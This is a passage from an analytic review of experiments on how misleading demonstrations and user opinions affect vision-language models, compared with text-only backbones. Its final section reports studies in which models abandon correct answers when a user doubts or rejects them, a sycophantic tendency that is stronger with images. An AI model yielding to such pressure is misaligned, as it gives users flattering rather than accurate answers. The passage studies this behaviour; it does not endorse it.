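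The defence improved accuracy by 3% against the text prefix and 12% against the combined one. It isn't clear whether these are percentage points or relative gains (at an accuracy of 50%, a relative gain of 12% is 6 points). The larger figure doesn't necessarily mean that the defence works better when images are involved. If the text prefix had lowered accuracy by 4 points and the combined prefix by 30, gains of 3 and 12 points would recover three quarters of the first loss and only 40% of the second. Some of the gain might also appear with no prefix. The probe that Burns and colleagues fitted to UnifiedQA's encoder beat the model's own answers by 1.7 points before they added any absurd trivia.

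### Which model lost more?

Even with complete accuracy figures, it can be unclear which of two models a prefix misled more. Suppose a prefix lowers a text-only model's accuracy from 85% to 70% on four-option questions, and a vision-language model's accuracy from 60% to 48% on four-option questions about images. Z is again the accuracy without the prefix and F the accuracy with it, and c is the 25% expected from guessing.

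| Measure | Formula | Text-only model | Vision-language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points lost | Z − F | **15** | 12 |
| Share of accuracy lost | (Z − F) / Z | 18% | **20%** |
| Share of above-chance accuracy lost | (Z − F) / (Z − c) | 25% | **34%** |
| Log-odds lost | ln[Z / (1 − Z)] − ln[F / (1 − F)] | **0.89** | 0.49 |

Bold marks the larger loss. The text-only model lost more by two of the measures and the vision-language model by the other two.

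Which of the two measures is appropriate depends on how the prefix affects a model. If it makes a random share r of all answers wrong, then F = Z − rZ, and r is the share of accuracy lost. If it turns a random share r of all answers into guesses, then F = Z − r(Z − c), and r is the share of above-chance accuracy lost. The vision-language model loses a larger share under either assumption.

Log-odds fit the Bayesian account better than accuracy does, because in that account each false example multiplies the odds by some factor. The text-only model's odds of being right fell from 5.7 to 1 to 2.3 to 1, a factor of 2.4. The vision-language model's odds fell by a factor of only 1.6. If they had also fallen by a factor of 2.4, its accuracy would have dropped 22 points, to 38%. The drop would have been that large because the same change in log-odds changes accuracy most when accuracy is near 50%.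 This calculation is only a rough guide, since it treats all questions as equally hard.

The chance level matters as much as the formula. A fall from 60% to 48% loses 34% of above-chance accuracy with four options, but about 20% when the model must produce its own answer and has almost no chance of guessing correctly. On yes-or-no questions, the same fall would take a model from 10 points above chance to 2 points below. Burns and colleagues used two options throughout, whereas visual question answering usually calls for a free short answer, so drops in the two kinds of test aren't directly comparable.

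Models also tend to start from a lower baseline on questions about images. In *TwinICL*, both models did better on the text version than on the image version of all five tasks, even when the prompt stated the task and contained no examples. A vision-language model's lower score may therefore come from difficulty reading the picture, and the size of its later drop depends partly on that starting score.

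### Following individual questions

An alternative is to count only the questions that a model first answers correctly. *Exploring Response Uncertainty in MLLMs* (2024) does this for twelve open multimodal models on nine datasets. The models changed 65% of their correct answers after a single deceptive cue. There is no equivalent figure for text-only models, and a deceptive cue is different from a series of wrongly answered questions, but the method would suit a comparison of models with different baseline accuracy.

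Calculating the share of correct answers that a model lost requires results for each question, because average accuracies give only a range. In the invented example, the text-only model lost at least 15 of its 85 correct answers per hundred questions, or 18%. It could have lost as many as 30 (35%) if it also corrected all 15 of its original errors. For the vision-language model, the range is 20% to 87%.

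However, the measure is biased against weaker models. Suppose that each model either knows an answer or guesses among the four options. The vision-language model then knows about 47% of the answers and guesses another 13% correctly, so 22% of its correct answers are lucky guesses, compared with 6% of the text-only model's. Suppose also that a prefix doesn't change what either model knows but makes both guess again. Three quarters of the lucky answers would become wrong, which is 17% of the vision-language model's correct answers and 4% of the text-only model's. The vision-language model would look four times as easy to mislead, although the prefix misled neither model. A control with correct answers in the prefix would reveal this bias, because it would make the models guess again in the same way.

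A model can also seem robust because demonstrations of any kind have little effect on it. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* reports that shuffling the labels of image demonstrations made little difference to small vision-language models. *Why Multimodal In-Context Learning Lags Behind?* (Wang and Li, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B on a puzzle presented either as text or as images. Four correct demonstrations raised its accuracy by about 50 points with text and 18 with images. If false demonstrations then did less damage as images than as text, the model might have learned less from the images. A fair comparison therefore also has to report how much each model gains from correct demonstrations.

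### One backbone before and after visual training

Two models picked off the shelf usually differ in size, training data and instruction tuning as well as in whether they take images. Comparing a vision-language model with its own backbone removes most of these differences. Let G be the accuracy gap. Then

G(vision-language model, images) − G(backbone, text) = [G(vision-language model, text) − G(backbone, text)] + [G(vision-language model, images) − G(vision-language model, text)]

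The first bracket is the effect of the extra training, and the second is the effect of presenting the material as images. Either effect could make a model easier to mislead, or the two could cancel out.

In *Sight Beyond Text*, Tu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) made the kind of comparison needed for the first bracket, but without false demonstrations. They trained six language models with 3 or 7 billion parameters by LLaVA's two-stage method, using 80,000 instructions about images in the second stage. They then removed the image encoder and the connector and tested the language models without images. Cihang Xie co-authored both this paper and the 2022 poster.

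The second stage used either full fine-tuning, which changes all the language model's weights, or LoRA, which leaves those weights unchanged and trains small matrices added to them. The table gives scores on mc2, a multiple-choice form of TruthfulQA that measures the share of probability a model assigns to true answers when the choices include several true and several false ones.

| Language model | Before | After full fine-tuning | After LoRA |
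|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 34.1% | 35.8% | not reported |
| Vicuna-7B | 47.0% | 35.8% | not reported |
| OpenLLaMA-3B | 34.6% | 32.9% | 35.6% |
| OpenAlpaca-3B | 34.2% | 34.2% | 38.0% |
| LLaMA2-7B | 38.9% | 40.2% | 46.0% |
| LLaMA2-chat-7B | 44.6% | 41.0% | 44.6% |

LoRA raised LLaMA2's score by 7.1 points, which is the best-known result and the largest gain in the table. The gain put LLaMA2 ahead of LLaMA2-chat, a version that Meta had trained on more than a million human annotations. Full fine-tuning raised LLaMA2's score by only 1.3 points, and it lowered the average score across all six models by about 2 points.

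Vicuna's loss of 11.2 points is larger than any of the gains. Vicuna is LLaMA with further training on conversations, and after full fine-tuning the two models had the same score. They were also within 0.2 points of each other on TruthfulQA's two other measures. The visual training may have erased any truthfulness Vicuna had gained from the conversations.

Images seem to account for little of the improvement. Tu and colleagues trained models on the text of the same instructions without the pictures and still saw most of the benefit. Including the pictures added an average of 2.5 percentage points. A comparison of text-only and vision-language models therefore needs a third model trained on the same extra text without images. Otherwise, an experimenter might attribute the effect of well-written instructions to vision.

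### Truthfulness and resistance to a prefix

LLaMA2's gain on TruthfulQA doesn't show that visual training makes a model harder to mislead with a false prefix. TruthfulQA's questions play on popular misconceptions that a model may have learned from its training data, whereas a misleading prefix puts false answers in the prompt. Tu and colleagues gave the models no false demonstrations, so their results give no value for F or the accuracy gap.

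One model can be more truthful than another without a false prefix but easier to mislead with one. Visual training would have had this effect on LLaMA2 if a false prefix had lowered the original model's score from 39% to 34% and the visually trained version's from 46% to 31%. (The scores after the prefix are invented.) Similarly, the absurd trivia used by Burns and colleagues lowered the accuracy of UnifiedQA but not of GPT-J, which was far less accurate to begin with.

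Visual training can also sharply reduce a model's accuracy. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, full fine-tuning lowered LLaMA-7B's accuracy from 75.1% to 47.5%, which is about chance. Like GPT-J, this model could look robust to misleading prefixes just because its accuracy has little room to fall. With LoRA, the average loss over five tests of general ability, including BoolQ, was only 0.17%, so models trained this way would be much better suited to a before-and-after test with misleading prefixes.

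*Training-Free Mitigation of Language Reasoning Degradation After Multimodal Instruction Tuning* (Ratzlaff, Luo and colleagues, 2024) compared three released LLaVA models with their backbones on eight text tasks. The version built on Mistral did worse than Mistral on every task except CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge. The two versions built on Vicuna matched or beat Vicuna on most tasks. All three lost accuracy on the mathematics problems of GSM8K and gained accuracy on CommonsenseQA. This was a later release of Vicuna than the one that became much less truthful, and the training data and tasks also differed. The effect of visual training on text ability evidently depends on the backbone, the recipe and the task, and its effect on resistance to false examples may vary as much.

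These researchers also averaged some of the backbone's weights back into the Mistral-based model. The more they mixed in, the closer its language performance came to that of the original Mistral, but its performance on images eventually declined. This produces a series of models between the backbone and the vision-language model. Testing each model in the series with a misleading prefix would show whether the accuracy gap changes steadily with the amount of visual training that remains, which would be stronger evidence than comparing only the backbone and the vision-language model.

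### What visual training leaves in place

In text models, attention heads in the middle and late layers copy labels from the examples. A vision-language model should inherit this weakness if visual training leaves those heads largely unchanged, and Choi, Choi and colleagues (2026) provide indirect evidence for this in *The Truth Stays in the Family*. They gave models a context (a text or an image), a question, and either a truthful or a hallucinated answer. For each attention head, they trained a probe to classify the answer as truthful or hallucinated, using the head's output at the last token. The head's "Truth Score" is the probe's accuracy on unseen examples.

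Heads that scored well in a backbone generally also scored well in the vision-language models made from it. The correlations between backbone and descendant scores ranged from about 0.77 to 0.98 in the Vicuna and Qwen2.5 families. When the experimenters scored backbone and descendant on different datasets, the correlations for the Vicuna family fell to between 0.51 and 0.64, but the correlation between Vicuna and the unrelated Mistral was close to zero. The attention weights also changed little. They differed by an average of about 0.03 between Vicuna and its LLaVA descendants, compared with 1.01 between Vicuna and Mistral.

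Choi and colleagues attribute the inheritance to where the heads are in the model. Visual training changed the early layers most, while 16 of the 20 highest-scoring heads in LLaVA-1.5 were in layers 10 to 31. But those layers make up 22 of the model's 32, so about 14 of 20 randomly chosen heads would be there too. The small change in the weights is better evidence.

A Truth Score doesn't directly measure how a head responds to a misleading prefix. A head can carry information about whether an answer fits its context without copying anything from wrongly answered examples. A correlation also doesn't detect changes that affect all heads alike, so if visual training weakened every head's signal by the same proportion, the correlation would still be 1. The result makes it likely that LLaVA kept much of Vicuna's mechanisms for using context, including any heads that copy labels, but it doesn't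 show whether LLaVA relies on those heads more or less than Vicuna did.

A broader benchmark suggests that vision-language models are more vulnerable. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Trust in Multimodal Large Language Models*, tested 30 models on 32 tasks and concluded that multimodal training and the use of images at test time both amplify risks already present in the underlying language model. They also added irrelevant images, such as random noise, blocks of colour or ordinary photographs, to some tasks that need only text, and the models' responses were very sensitive to these images. The conclusion about amplified risks covers privacy, bias and harmful content as well as truthfulness, so it can't replace a test with false examples. The results with irrelevant images suggest that such a test could include a condition with an irrelevant image, to separate the effect of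 having to read an image from the effect of its presence in the prompt.

No study since the 2022 poster seems to have given the same misleading prefix to a backbone and to the vision-language model made from it, so the only direct comparison predates LLaVA and all the newer models discussed here. Work on false text and vision-language models has continued, but Zhang, Ding and colleagues still described these models' robustness to textual misinformation as under-explored in *Do Images Speak Louder than Words?* (January 2026).

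## Wrong answers in demonstrations with images

A demonstration for visual question answering might pair a photograph of a yellow school bus with the question "What colour is the bus?" and the answer "yellow". A model can learn from how the answer matches the image. It can also learn from the answer text alone, which shows that a single colour word is enough and provides one to copy. Over several demonstrations, it can also learn how often each answer occurs and favour the most common one.

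A wrong answer can mislead the model in any of these ways. If experimenters change "yellow" to "green", the answer no longer fits the image, but the prompt also now contains the word "green", which the model could copy without using the photograph. Researchers separate these effects by changing one part of each demonstration at a time.

| Change | Does the answer fit the image? | Does the answer suit the question? | Frequency of each answer |
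|---|---|---|---|
| Random image | Usually not | Yes | Same |
| No image | No image to fit | Yes | Same |
| Random answer | Usually not | Not always | May change |
| Answers shuffled among the demonstrations | Usually not | Yes, if every demonstration asks the same question | Same |

### Random images and random answers

In *How to Configure Good In-Context Sequence for Visual Question Answering*, Li, Peng and colleagues (2023) made several of these changes to demonstrations for OpenFlamingo, an open vision-language model that accepts a series of images with text. They used VQA v2.0 (VQAv2 in the table); OK-VQA, which has questions that need outside knowledge; and VizWiz, which has questions, many of them unanswerable, from blind people about photographs they took. The table shows the accuracy of the model's second version, averaged over prompts with four and eight demonstrations.

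| Dataset | Choice of demonstrations | Unchanged | Random images | Random answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQAv2 | random | 49.9% | 49.7% | 48.9% |
| VQAv2 | similar questions | 48.8% | 46.2% | 42.7% |
| OK-VQA | random | 36.7% | 36.2% | 29.9% |
| OK-VQA | similar questions | 37.5% | 33.3% | 20.5% |
| VizWiz | random | 27.2% | 35.1% | 15.0% |
| VizWiz | similar questions | 34.2% | 32.0% | 15.4% |

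Random answers hurt performance more than random images in every row, even though both changes break the link between image and answer. The difference must come from the text. With a random image, "What colour is the bus? Yellow" still makes sense as a question and answer, so a model that learns mainly from the text loses little.

Li and colleagues argue that the model uses demonstrations to recognise the task rather than to learn which answers go with which inputs. They cite the first row, where random answers lowered the score by only one point. The other rows fit that conclusion less well. On VizWiz, accuracy fell by almost half even with randomly chosen demonstrations.

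Wrong answers may have lowered accuracy more on VizWiz than on VQAv2 because correct demonstrations help more on VizWiz. Going from 4 to 16 correct demonstrations raised accuracy by 17 points on VizWiz but only 2 on VQAv2. Part of that benefit may come from learning that "unanswerable" is a possible answer. *From Introspection to Best Practices* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested seven models on questions that nobody could answer from the image. The 80-billion-parameter version of IDEFICS, another open model, correctly gave an "I don't know" type of reply 2% of the time with no demonstrations and about 60% of the time with eight random ones, drawn from a pool in which half the questions were unanswerable. The model could have made this gain from the answer text alone, since replying "I don't know" to every question would have scored 100%.

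Images also matter more when the text in the demonstrations provides less information about the task. Bertini Baldassini and colleagues tested the 9-billion-parameter IDEFICS with 16 demonstrations. On visual question answering, random or missing images lowered the score by 1.2 to 1.5 points, while random questions lowered it by 9.5. But in the image-classification datasets CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, each demonstration is just an image and a label, and the label provides very little information about the task without its image. On these datasets, random or missing images lowered accuracy almost to the zero-shot level.

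Xu and colleagues found a similar split within question answering. Changing the images barely affected the larger IDEFICS model on medical questions, but it made a smaller IDEFICS model worse at extracting information from pictures of documents. Random or mismatched answers reduced accuracy below the zero-shot level on the document task and on one of the medical datasets.

### Copied and frequent answers

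Demonstrations with correct answers can mislead a model too. In one example from Li and colleagues, when asked about the pattern on some bed sheets, OpenFlamingo replied "alligator and bear", the answer to a similar question about a different image. With 16 VQAv2 demonstrations, the answer from the second version of OpenFlamingo matched an answer in the prompt 37% of the time when the demonstrations were random, 54% when they had similar images and 80% when they had similar questions.

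These figures overstate copying, because similar questions often have the same correct answer. In a stricter test, the demonstrations included the same question and image the model was then asked about, with either the right answer or a wrong one. The second version of OpenFlamingo repeated the right answer 45.8% of the time and the wrong answer 45.7% of the time. Some of the matches with wrong answers may be accidental, especially on yes-or-no questions, but a model that checked the answer against the image should have repeated the right one more often. The first version repeated the right answer 47.4% of the time and the wrong answer 37.1% of the time.

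Answer text can also help a model that ignores the demonstration images. Li and colleagues chose demonstrations that were similar to both the real question and its correct answer, which is impossible in ordinary use because the answer isn't known. Accuracy on VQAv2 rose to 61.5%, and it was still 60.9% when they replaced all the demonstration images with random ones.

For classification, Bertini Baldassini and colleagues compared IDEFICS with a simple vote among the demonstrations, which uses no language model. The vote picks

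answer = the R with the largest Σ exp(Sᵢ), summed over the demonstrations i whose answer is R

where Sᵢ is the similarity between demonstration i and the real input, according to CLIP. Suppose three demonstrations have the labels "cat", "dog" and "dog" and similarities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6. "Cat" gets exp(0.9) = 2.5 and "dog" gets exp(0.7) + exp(0.6) = 3.8, so the vote picks "dog" even though the closest example is a cat.

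IDEFICS was about as accurate as this vote when the demonstrations were chosen for similarity. This doesn't prove that the model was voting, since the two could be right about different images. But a model that behaves like the vote will follow wrong labels whenever they outweigh the right ones. Random labels did lower accuracy more when the demonstration images resembled the image the model was asked about than when the demonstration images were chosen at random. Text models were also easier to mislead with similar examples.

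The order of demonstrations also affects how often a model copies their answers. In visual question answering, when the most similar demonstration came last, IDEFICS repeated its answer exactly about 12% of the time, excluding yes-or-no answers. Reversing the order made this copying less frequent, but the model still copied recent answers more than those of the most similar demonstrations. With randomly chosen demonstrations, exact copies were extremely rare.

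When the images and text in demonstrations don't match, a model can favour common words and answers. When Bertini Baldassini and colleagues paired captions with random images, IDEFICS overused the most frequent words and phrases in the caption dataset, and did so more with 32 demonstrations than with 4. On the COCO dataset, its captions were worse than with no demonstrations. When demonstrations for visual question answering contained random questions, it often answered "no", the most frequent answer in the dataset.

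### Flipped yes-or-no answers

Xu and colleagues also flipped the answers in demonstrations from AMBER, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about what an image contains. For instance, an image without two cats came with the question "Are there two cats in the image?" and the answer "Yes". They gave each model eight such demonstrations and scored 500 test questions against the true answers, so a model that followed the demonstrations and flipped its own answers would score below 50%.

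Six models with 4 to 80 billion parameters and no instruction tuning did not follow the flipped answers when the demonstrations were random or had similar images. When the demonstrations had similar questions, the accuracy of all six fell well below 50%. Xu and colleagues suspect that choosing similar text is effective because the flipped labels convey their rule mainly through text.

The models may be copying answers from similar demonstrations rather than learning to reverse them. If most photographs of grass show green grass, the flipped answer to "Is the grass green?" is usually "no". A model that copies "no" from eight earlier questions about grass will then usually be wrong about the ninth, even if it ignores the images and has not learned to reverse answers. An experimenter could check for this by choosing test questions whose true answer is the opposite of the true answer to the similar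 demonstrations. Copying would then give the right answer, and reversal would give the wrong one.

GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, gave factual answers regardless of how the researchers chose the demonstrations. Xu and colleagues speculate that its safety mechanisms made it refuse to give false answers. Instruction tuning may also explain this, since the instruction-tuned PaLM models also resisted flipped labels in text. The experiment can't separate these explanations because GPT-4o also differed from the other six models in size and training.

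Changing a label doesn't always make it false. For example, Open MI, a task in the 2024 few-shot benchmark VL-ICL Bench, gives made-up names to kinds of object. The names have no ordinary meaning, so a model has to connect each one to its images. In *Watch and Learn*, Shabtay, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) report that Qwen3-VL-8B scored 72% on this task and two other models scored about 50%. After training on other tasks with image demonstrations, the three models scored between 84% and 98%. This suggests that they had used the link between image and label poorly but could learn to use it better.

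### Weaker learning from images

Comparing text and image versions of the same demonstrations shows how large this weakness is. *TwinICL* builds its tasks from sequences drawn from 12 named shapes. In one selection task, the hidden rule is to name the second shape, so the answer to "pentagon, heart, square, triangle, circle" is "heart". The text version lists the shapes' names, and the image version shows the shapes. Both versions give the answers as text, and all the answers are correct.

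With 16 demonstrations, six open models from the Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 families scored 12 to 29 points lower on images than on text, averaged over 38 tasks. On the selection tasks, the difference ranged from 17.5 points for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B (65.2% on text and 47.8% on images) to 49.4 points for Gemma 4-26B-A4B (89.5% and 40.0%). These differences were calculated before rounding. On tasks about relations between shapes, the difference was at most 4.3 points, but the models scored close to chance on many of these tasks in both versions.

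Learning from examples does not explain all of this difference. When the prompt stated the rule and included no demonstrations, GPT-5.4 still scored 19 points lower on images than on text, and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B scored 52 points lower, averaged over the five tasks mentioned earlier.

Models can also largely overcome this weakness with help. Without being told the rule, GPT-5.4 scored 59.4% on the image versions of these five tasks with 16 demonstrations. An instruction to find the shared rule raised this to 73.6%, and letting the model reason before it answered raised it to 99%. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B reached only 61.8% with both kinds of help, but captions naming the shapes raised its score to 97%.

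Wang and Li looked for an internal cause of the difference they had found between text and image demonstrations. In their puzzle, one object differs from the rest, and the demonstrations show whether to answer with its colour or its shape. With four demonstrations, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 24.8 points lower on images than on text. The difference was 4.3 points for the 32-billion-parameter version, and it was also smaller for the larger of two Gemma 3 models.

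In the middle layers, the models connected labels to the right parts of the demonstration images, even when the final answer was wrong. The word "gray" in a demonstration, for instance, directed attention to the gray object in its image. But in those layers, the position where the model produces its answer barely attended to the demonstrations. It attended to them only in late layers, where the connection between each label and its object had become less clear. Wang and Li conclude that the models infer the rule from the demonstrations but don't reliably apply it to the actual question.

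Shabtay and colleagues' interventions give limited support for this explanation. Spreading attention evenly over the image tokens lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy to about its zero-shot level, which shows that the model needs to attend to particular parts of the images. The same intervention reduced Gemma-3-27B's accuracy to zero, so it must have disrupted more than the use of demonstrations. A more targeted intervention, which strengthened late attention to the image parts that the labels had picked out earlier, raised accuracy by at most about one point and did not improve Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy.

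Their own experiments on Qwen3-VL-8B show that a model can read the images and can learn from examples without managing to combine the two. They used two tasks from an existing benchmark, such as combining a red and a blue number by an operation that the demonstrations reveal:

| Form of the task | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations and question as text | 99.8% |
| Images, with an instruction specific to the task | 78.3% |
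| Images, with a general instruction to use the demonstrations | 44.8% |

When the model first transcribed the images and then answered from its own descriptions, it again scored almost 100%, so its errors did not come from misreading the numbers. The fall from 78.3% to 44.8% suggests that the model relied on hints in the instruction for much of what it should have learned from the demonstrations.

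Shabtay and colleagues attribute the weakness to missing training data, since web text contains many question-and-answer patterns but comparable series of images are probably rare. They made a training set called MIME, in which no text states the rule that links images to answers. Adding it to the training data of LLaVA-1.5-13B raised accuracy on five tasks from 18.9% to 39.7%, while adding the same number of ordinary conversations about several images raised it only to 21.5%. DTAD, a method that also hides some of the demonstration answers during training, increased Qwen3-VL-8B's attention to the demonstration images in late layers.

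### Demonstrations that overcome expectations

Large models can learn a lot from image demonstrations when the task is clear. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, a study from Princeton University, used pictures that contradict a model's priors, such as a peacock with three legs. Models often answered "2" when asked how many legs were visible. The study covered leg counts, animal colours, traffic sign shapes, the direction objects face and their relative positions.

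Sixteen correct demonstrations raised the accuracy of Qwen3-VL 235B by 27.2 points on the contradictory pictures and by 2.9 points on ordinary ones. The accuracy of the 32-billion-parameter version rose by 15.1 points on the contradictory pictures and fell by 1.6 points on the ordinary ones. Favouring a frequent answer could not have produced these gains, because the demonstrations included each answer about equally often. Learning the answer format can't explain the gains either, because it should have helped with both kinds of picture.

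The study describes the effect with the same kind of average that Xie and colleagues used for text, but averages over ways of answering instead of concepts. For example, a model could recall how many legs peacocks have or count the legs in the picture. Both methods usually give the right answer for an ordinary peacock. Demonstrations that pair unusual animals with correct counts make counting more probable.

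To see whether the models' attention changed accordingly, the experimenters used the logit lens and a related method to find image tokens that decode to words like "peacock", which support the expected answer, and others that decode to words like "leg", which support the correct one. After 16 demonstrations, the models attended less to the first group and more to the second. The experimenters measured this in Qwen3-VL models with 4 and 32 billion parameters and in two Gemma 4 models, but not in the 235-billion-parameter model with the largest gain.

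A change in attention may accompany better answers without causing them, so the experimenters blocked the "peacock" kind of token without giving any demonstrations. This raised Qwen3-VL 32B's accuracy on leg counts by 14.2 points and helped on all five tasks. Blocking the same number of random image tokens helped less, so the tokens that support the expected answer seem to cause some of the errors.

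The controls also show that answer text alone did not improve accuracy here. On leg counts, Qwen3-VL 32B scored 32.1% with no demonstrations and 54.4% with 16 normal ones, but only 28.4% when blank images replaced the demonstration images. Correct demonstrations can also hurt performance if they come from another task, as with trivia placed before a film review. Sixteen correctly answered questions about the colours of simple shapes lowered accuracy on leg counts to 20.2%.

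The Bayesian account suggests misleading a model in a way the Princeton study did not try. If the demonstrations paired pictures of three-legged peacocks with the answer "2", each answer would be false for its picture but true of peacocks in general. A model that learned well from images might then learn to ignore them.

### Whether weaker learning protects a model

If vision-language models learn little from image demonstrations, pairing images with false answers might do them little harm. The false answer text could still mislead them because they can copy it without using the image.

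The clearest evidence for the first part comes from an appendix of the Princeton study, in which the experimenters shuffled the answers among 32 demonstrations with simple shapes. Qwen3-VL 2B scored 63.7% with no demonstrations and 63.4% with the shuffled ones. Qwen3-VL 235B fell from 81.1% to 57.5%, and the loss grew with model size. Shuffling leaves the answer words and their frequencies unchanged, so the large model's loss must come from the mismatch between images and answers. The small model's score could have fallen a lot, since the tasks had five or six possible answers and guessing would score at most 20%.

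The experiment by Shabtay and colleagues comes closer to a direct test, because it measures the same model before and after training that improves its use of image demonstrations. These are Qwen3-VL-8B's average accuracies on five tasks with four demonstrations:

| Demonstrations | Before training | After MIME | After MIME and DTAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 66.6% | 88.6% | 90.0% |
| None | 32.4% | 25.7% | 30.1% |
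| Answers shuffled | 35.7% | 36.3% | 39.3% |
| Examples of a different rule | 16.4% | 10.0% | 8.5% |

The gap in accuracy between correct and shuffled answers grew from 30.9 points before training to 52.3 after MIME, entirely because the model benefited more from correct demonstrations. Better learning made the model more vulnerable by this measure, but its accuracy after shuffled answers hardly changed and was higher than with no demonstrations in all three cases. Learning little from images is only weak protection against wrong answers, since it works by leaving the model less accuracy to lose.

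However, the score without demonstrations is a poor baseline here, because the general instruction doesn't specify the task and a model without examples often lacks the information it needs to answer. In the Princeton test, the question was clear, and with false image-answer pairs the largest model fell far below its score without demonstrations. Such pairs can therefore make a capable model worse at something it could already do.

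Shuffled demonstrations may also be less false than they seem, because a random shuffle leaves, on average, one of the four demonstrations with its own answer. In another test, Shabtay and colleagues shuffled the images instead of the answers and found almost the same losses. They take this to mean that the rule is in the pairing of image and answer, not in either alone. But each demonstration consists of only an image and an answer, so both shuffles produce the same kind of mismatched pairs and should cause similar losses.

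The examples of a different rule did more damage, but their answers were correct for that rule, and a model that followed them had learned the rule they showed. Compared with having no demonstrations, they lowered the score by about 16 points both before training and after MIME, and by 22 points after DTAD, the method designed to make the model rely more on images.

The evidence for the second part, that false answer text still influences the model, comes mostly from older models. For OpenFlamingo on OK-VQA, wrong answers lowered the score by 17 points with similar questions, while wrong images lowered it by only 4. The flipped yes-or-no answers also had an effect only when the questions were similar. Wang and Li's results suggest how false answers could influence newer models. The final position attends to the demonstrations' labels in late layers, even when the link between label and image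 has weakened, and late attention heads in text models copy labels. But Wang and Li used only correct labels and did not test whether the model copied them.

OpenFlamingo's two versions also suggest that a model can be slow to learn from the text of its demonstrations as well as from their images. The second version, trained on 180 million pairs of images and text instead of 15 million, learned new pairings of questions and answers better than the first. On OK-VQA with random demonstrations, wrong answers lowered its score by 6.8 points, compared with 0.6 for the first version. Its language model was also different, so the training on images may not be the reason. Improving one kind of learning may still improve the other.

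These experiments made answers false by pairing them with images they did not match, whereas the images in the 2022 visual prefix agreed with the false text. A model that relies on the match between answer and image might resist a photograph of a yellow bus labelled "green" but accept a false statement that comes with a fitting picture.

The paired prompts of *TwinICL* would allow a better test of the first part. Experimenters could put the same wrong answers into the text and image versions, then compare the harm from wrong answers with the gain from correct ones in each version. They would also need to vary the model's size and whether it reasons before answering. Larger size and reasoning both reduced the difference between text and images in some of the experiments above, so any protection that comes from learning poorly from images may disappear in stronger models.

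## Comparing image and text inputs within one model

A vision-language model can answer the same question from a photograph or from a sentence describing the photograph. If misleading text changes more of the model's answers when it is given the photograph than when it is given the sentence, differences in model size or training can't be the reason, because the same model gave both sets of answers. A comparison with the model's text-only backbone can't rule out the effect of visual training, because the backbone hasn't had that training.

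The studies in this section mislead models with a user's opinion or a false statement about the question being asked, rather than with wrongly answered examples. They therefore provide only indirect evidence about misleading few-shot prefixes.

### User opinions about pictures and descriptions

In *Pointing to a Llama and Call it a Camel*, Pi, Miao and colleagues (2025) tested six models on yes-or-no questions from the MME benchmark. They used questions about the presence, number, position and colour of objects because a short description can easily include such facts. In the image condition, the model saw the picture. In the text condition, they told the model to assume that it saw an image and gave it a description containing the relevant fact. For a question about whether a boy's shirt is blue, the description might be "An image of a boy wearing a blue shirt."

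The experimenters then added one of six opinions. In four of them, the user says right after the question that the answer is or isn't a particular option, which may be right or wrong, and adds "but I'm really not sure". In the other two, the user asks the model to try again because an earlier answer, either right or wrong, doesn't seem right. Since there are only two possible answers, three of the six opinions push the model towards the wrong one: the user suggests it, doubts the right one, or rejects a right answer already given.

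The flip rate here covers all six opinions, including those that favour the right answer. For each of the four kinds of question, the score adds the percentage of questions answered correctly to the percentage of images with both questions correct, so the maximum total is 800. The last two columns, calculated from the published scores, show how far the score fell on average with the three misleading opinions.

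| Model | Flip rate, image | Flip rate, text | Score without opinion, image | Score without opinion, text | Points lost, image | Points lost, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2-8B | 19.4% | 13.5% | 690 | 770 | 212 | 206 |
| InternVL2-Llama3-76B | 13.1% | 0.1% | 683 | 795 | 159 | 0 |
| LLaMA3-LLaVA-Next-8B | 15.6% | 5.0% | 693 | 785 | 167 | 71 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 8.7% | 2.1% | 700 | 780 | 75 | 28 |
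| Qwen2-VL-72B | 8.5% | 0.8% | 730 | 795 | 56 | 15 |
| GPT-4o | 12.4% | 7.5% | 677 | 690 | 80 | 0 |

All six models changed their answers more often with images than with text descriptions, a difference Pi and colleagues call the "sycophantic modality gap". The rates are consistent with 240 questions, each asked with six opinions, for a total of 1,440 answers. If so, InternVL2-Llama3-76B changed about 188 answers with images and two with descriptions.

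These flip rates include corrections, so they overstate how often opinions misled the models. GPT-4o changed 7.5% of its answers in the text condition, but its average score was the same with misleading opinions as with no opinions. With the three opinions that favoured the right answer, its text score rose by 30 to 75 points.

The points lost show a similar pattern for five of the models, but InternVL2-8B lost about as much with text as with images. Nearly all of its loss with text came when the user rejected a right answer, which lowered its score from 770 to 128. With each of the other five opinions, its score stayed at 765 or above. With images, it also lost more than 230 points when the user hesitantly suggested the wrong answer, compared with at most 5 when it was given a written description instead.

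GPT-4o's results with images don't look like simple agreement with the user. Its score rose from 677 to 714 when the user suggested the wrong answer and fell to 632 when the user suggested the right one. Its losses came when the user doubted or rejected the right answer.

### Low confidence in images

Pi and colleagues suggest that models are more easily misled about images than about text because they are less confident about images. They attribute this to training, which usually includes far fewer examples with images than with text alone. Increasing Qwen2-VL from 7 to 72 billion parameters cut its flip rate by more than half with text but hardly changed it with images. This fits their explanation if a larger backbone mainly improves the handling of text.

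To test the explanation, Pi and colleagues lowered the resolution of the images, this time using 11 kinds of MME question. At a sixteenth of the original resolution, the flip rate rose by 2.7 points for InternVL2-8B, 1.4 for InternVL2-Llama3-76B and 3.7 for LLaMA3-LLaVA-Next-8B. They tested the two Qwen models only down to a quarter of the original resolution, where the flip rate rose by 1.3 points for the smaller model and 0.1 for the larger.

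These increases are all in the same direction, but they are small next to the 6-to-13-point differences between images and text for the same three models. One result suggests that lost accuracy isn't the only cause. When no opinion was given, InternVL2-Llama3-76B scored the same at full resolution and at a sixteenth of it, but an opinion changed more of its answers at the lower resolution. The experiment varied image quality and did not measure confidence itself.

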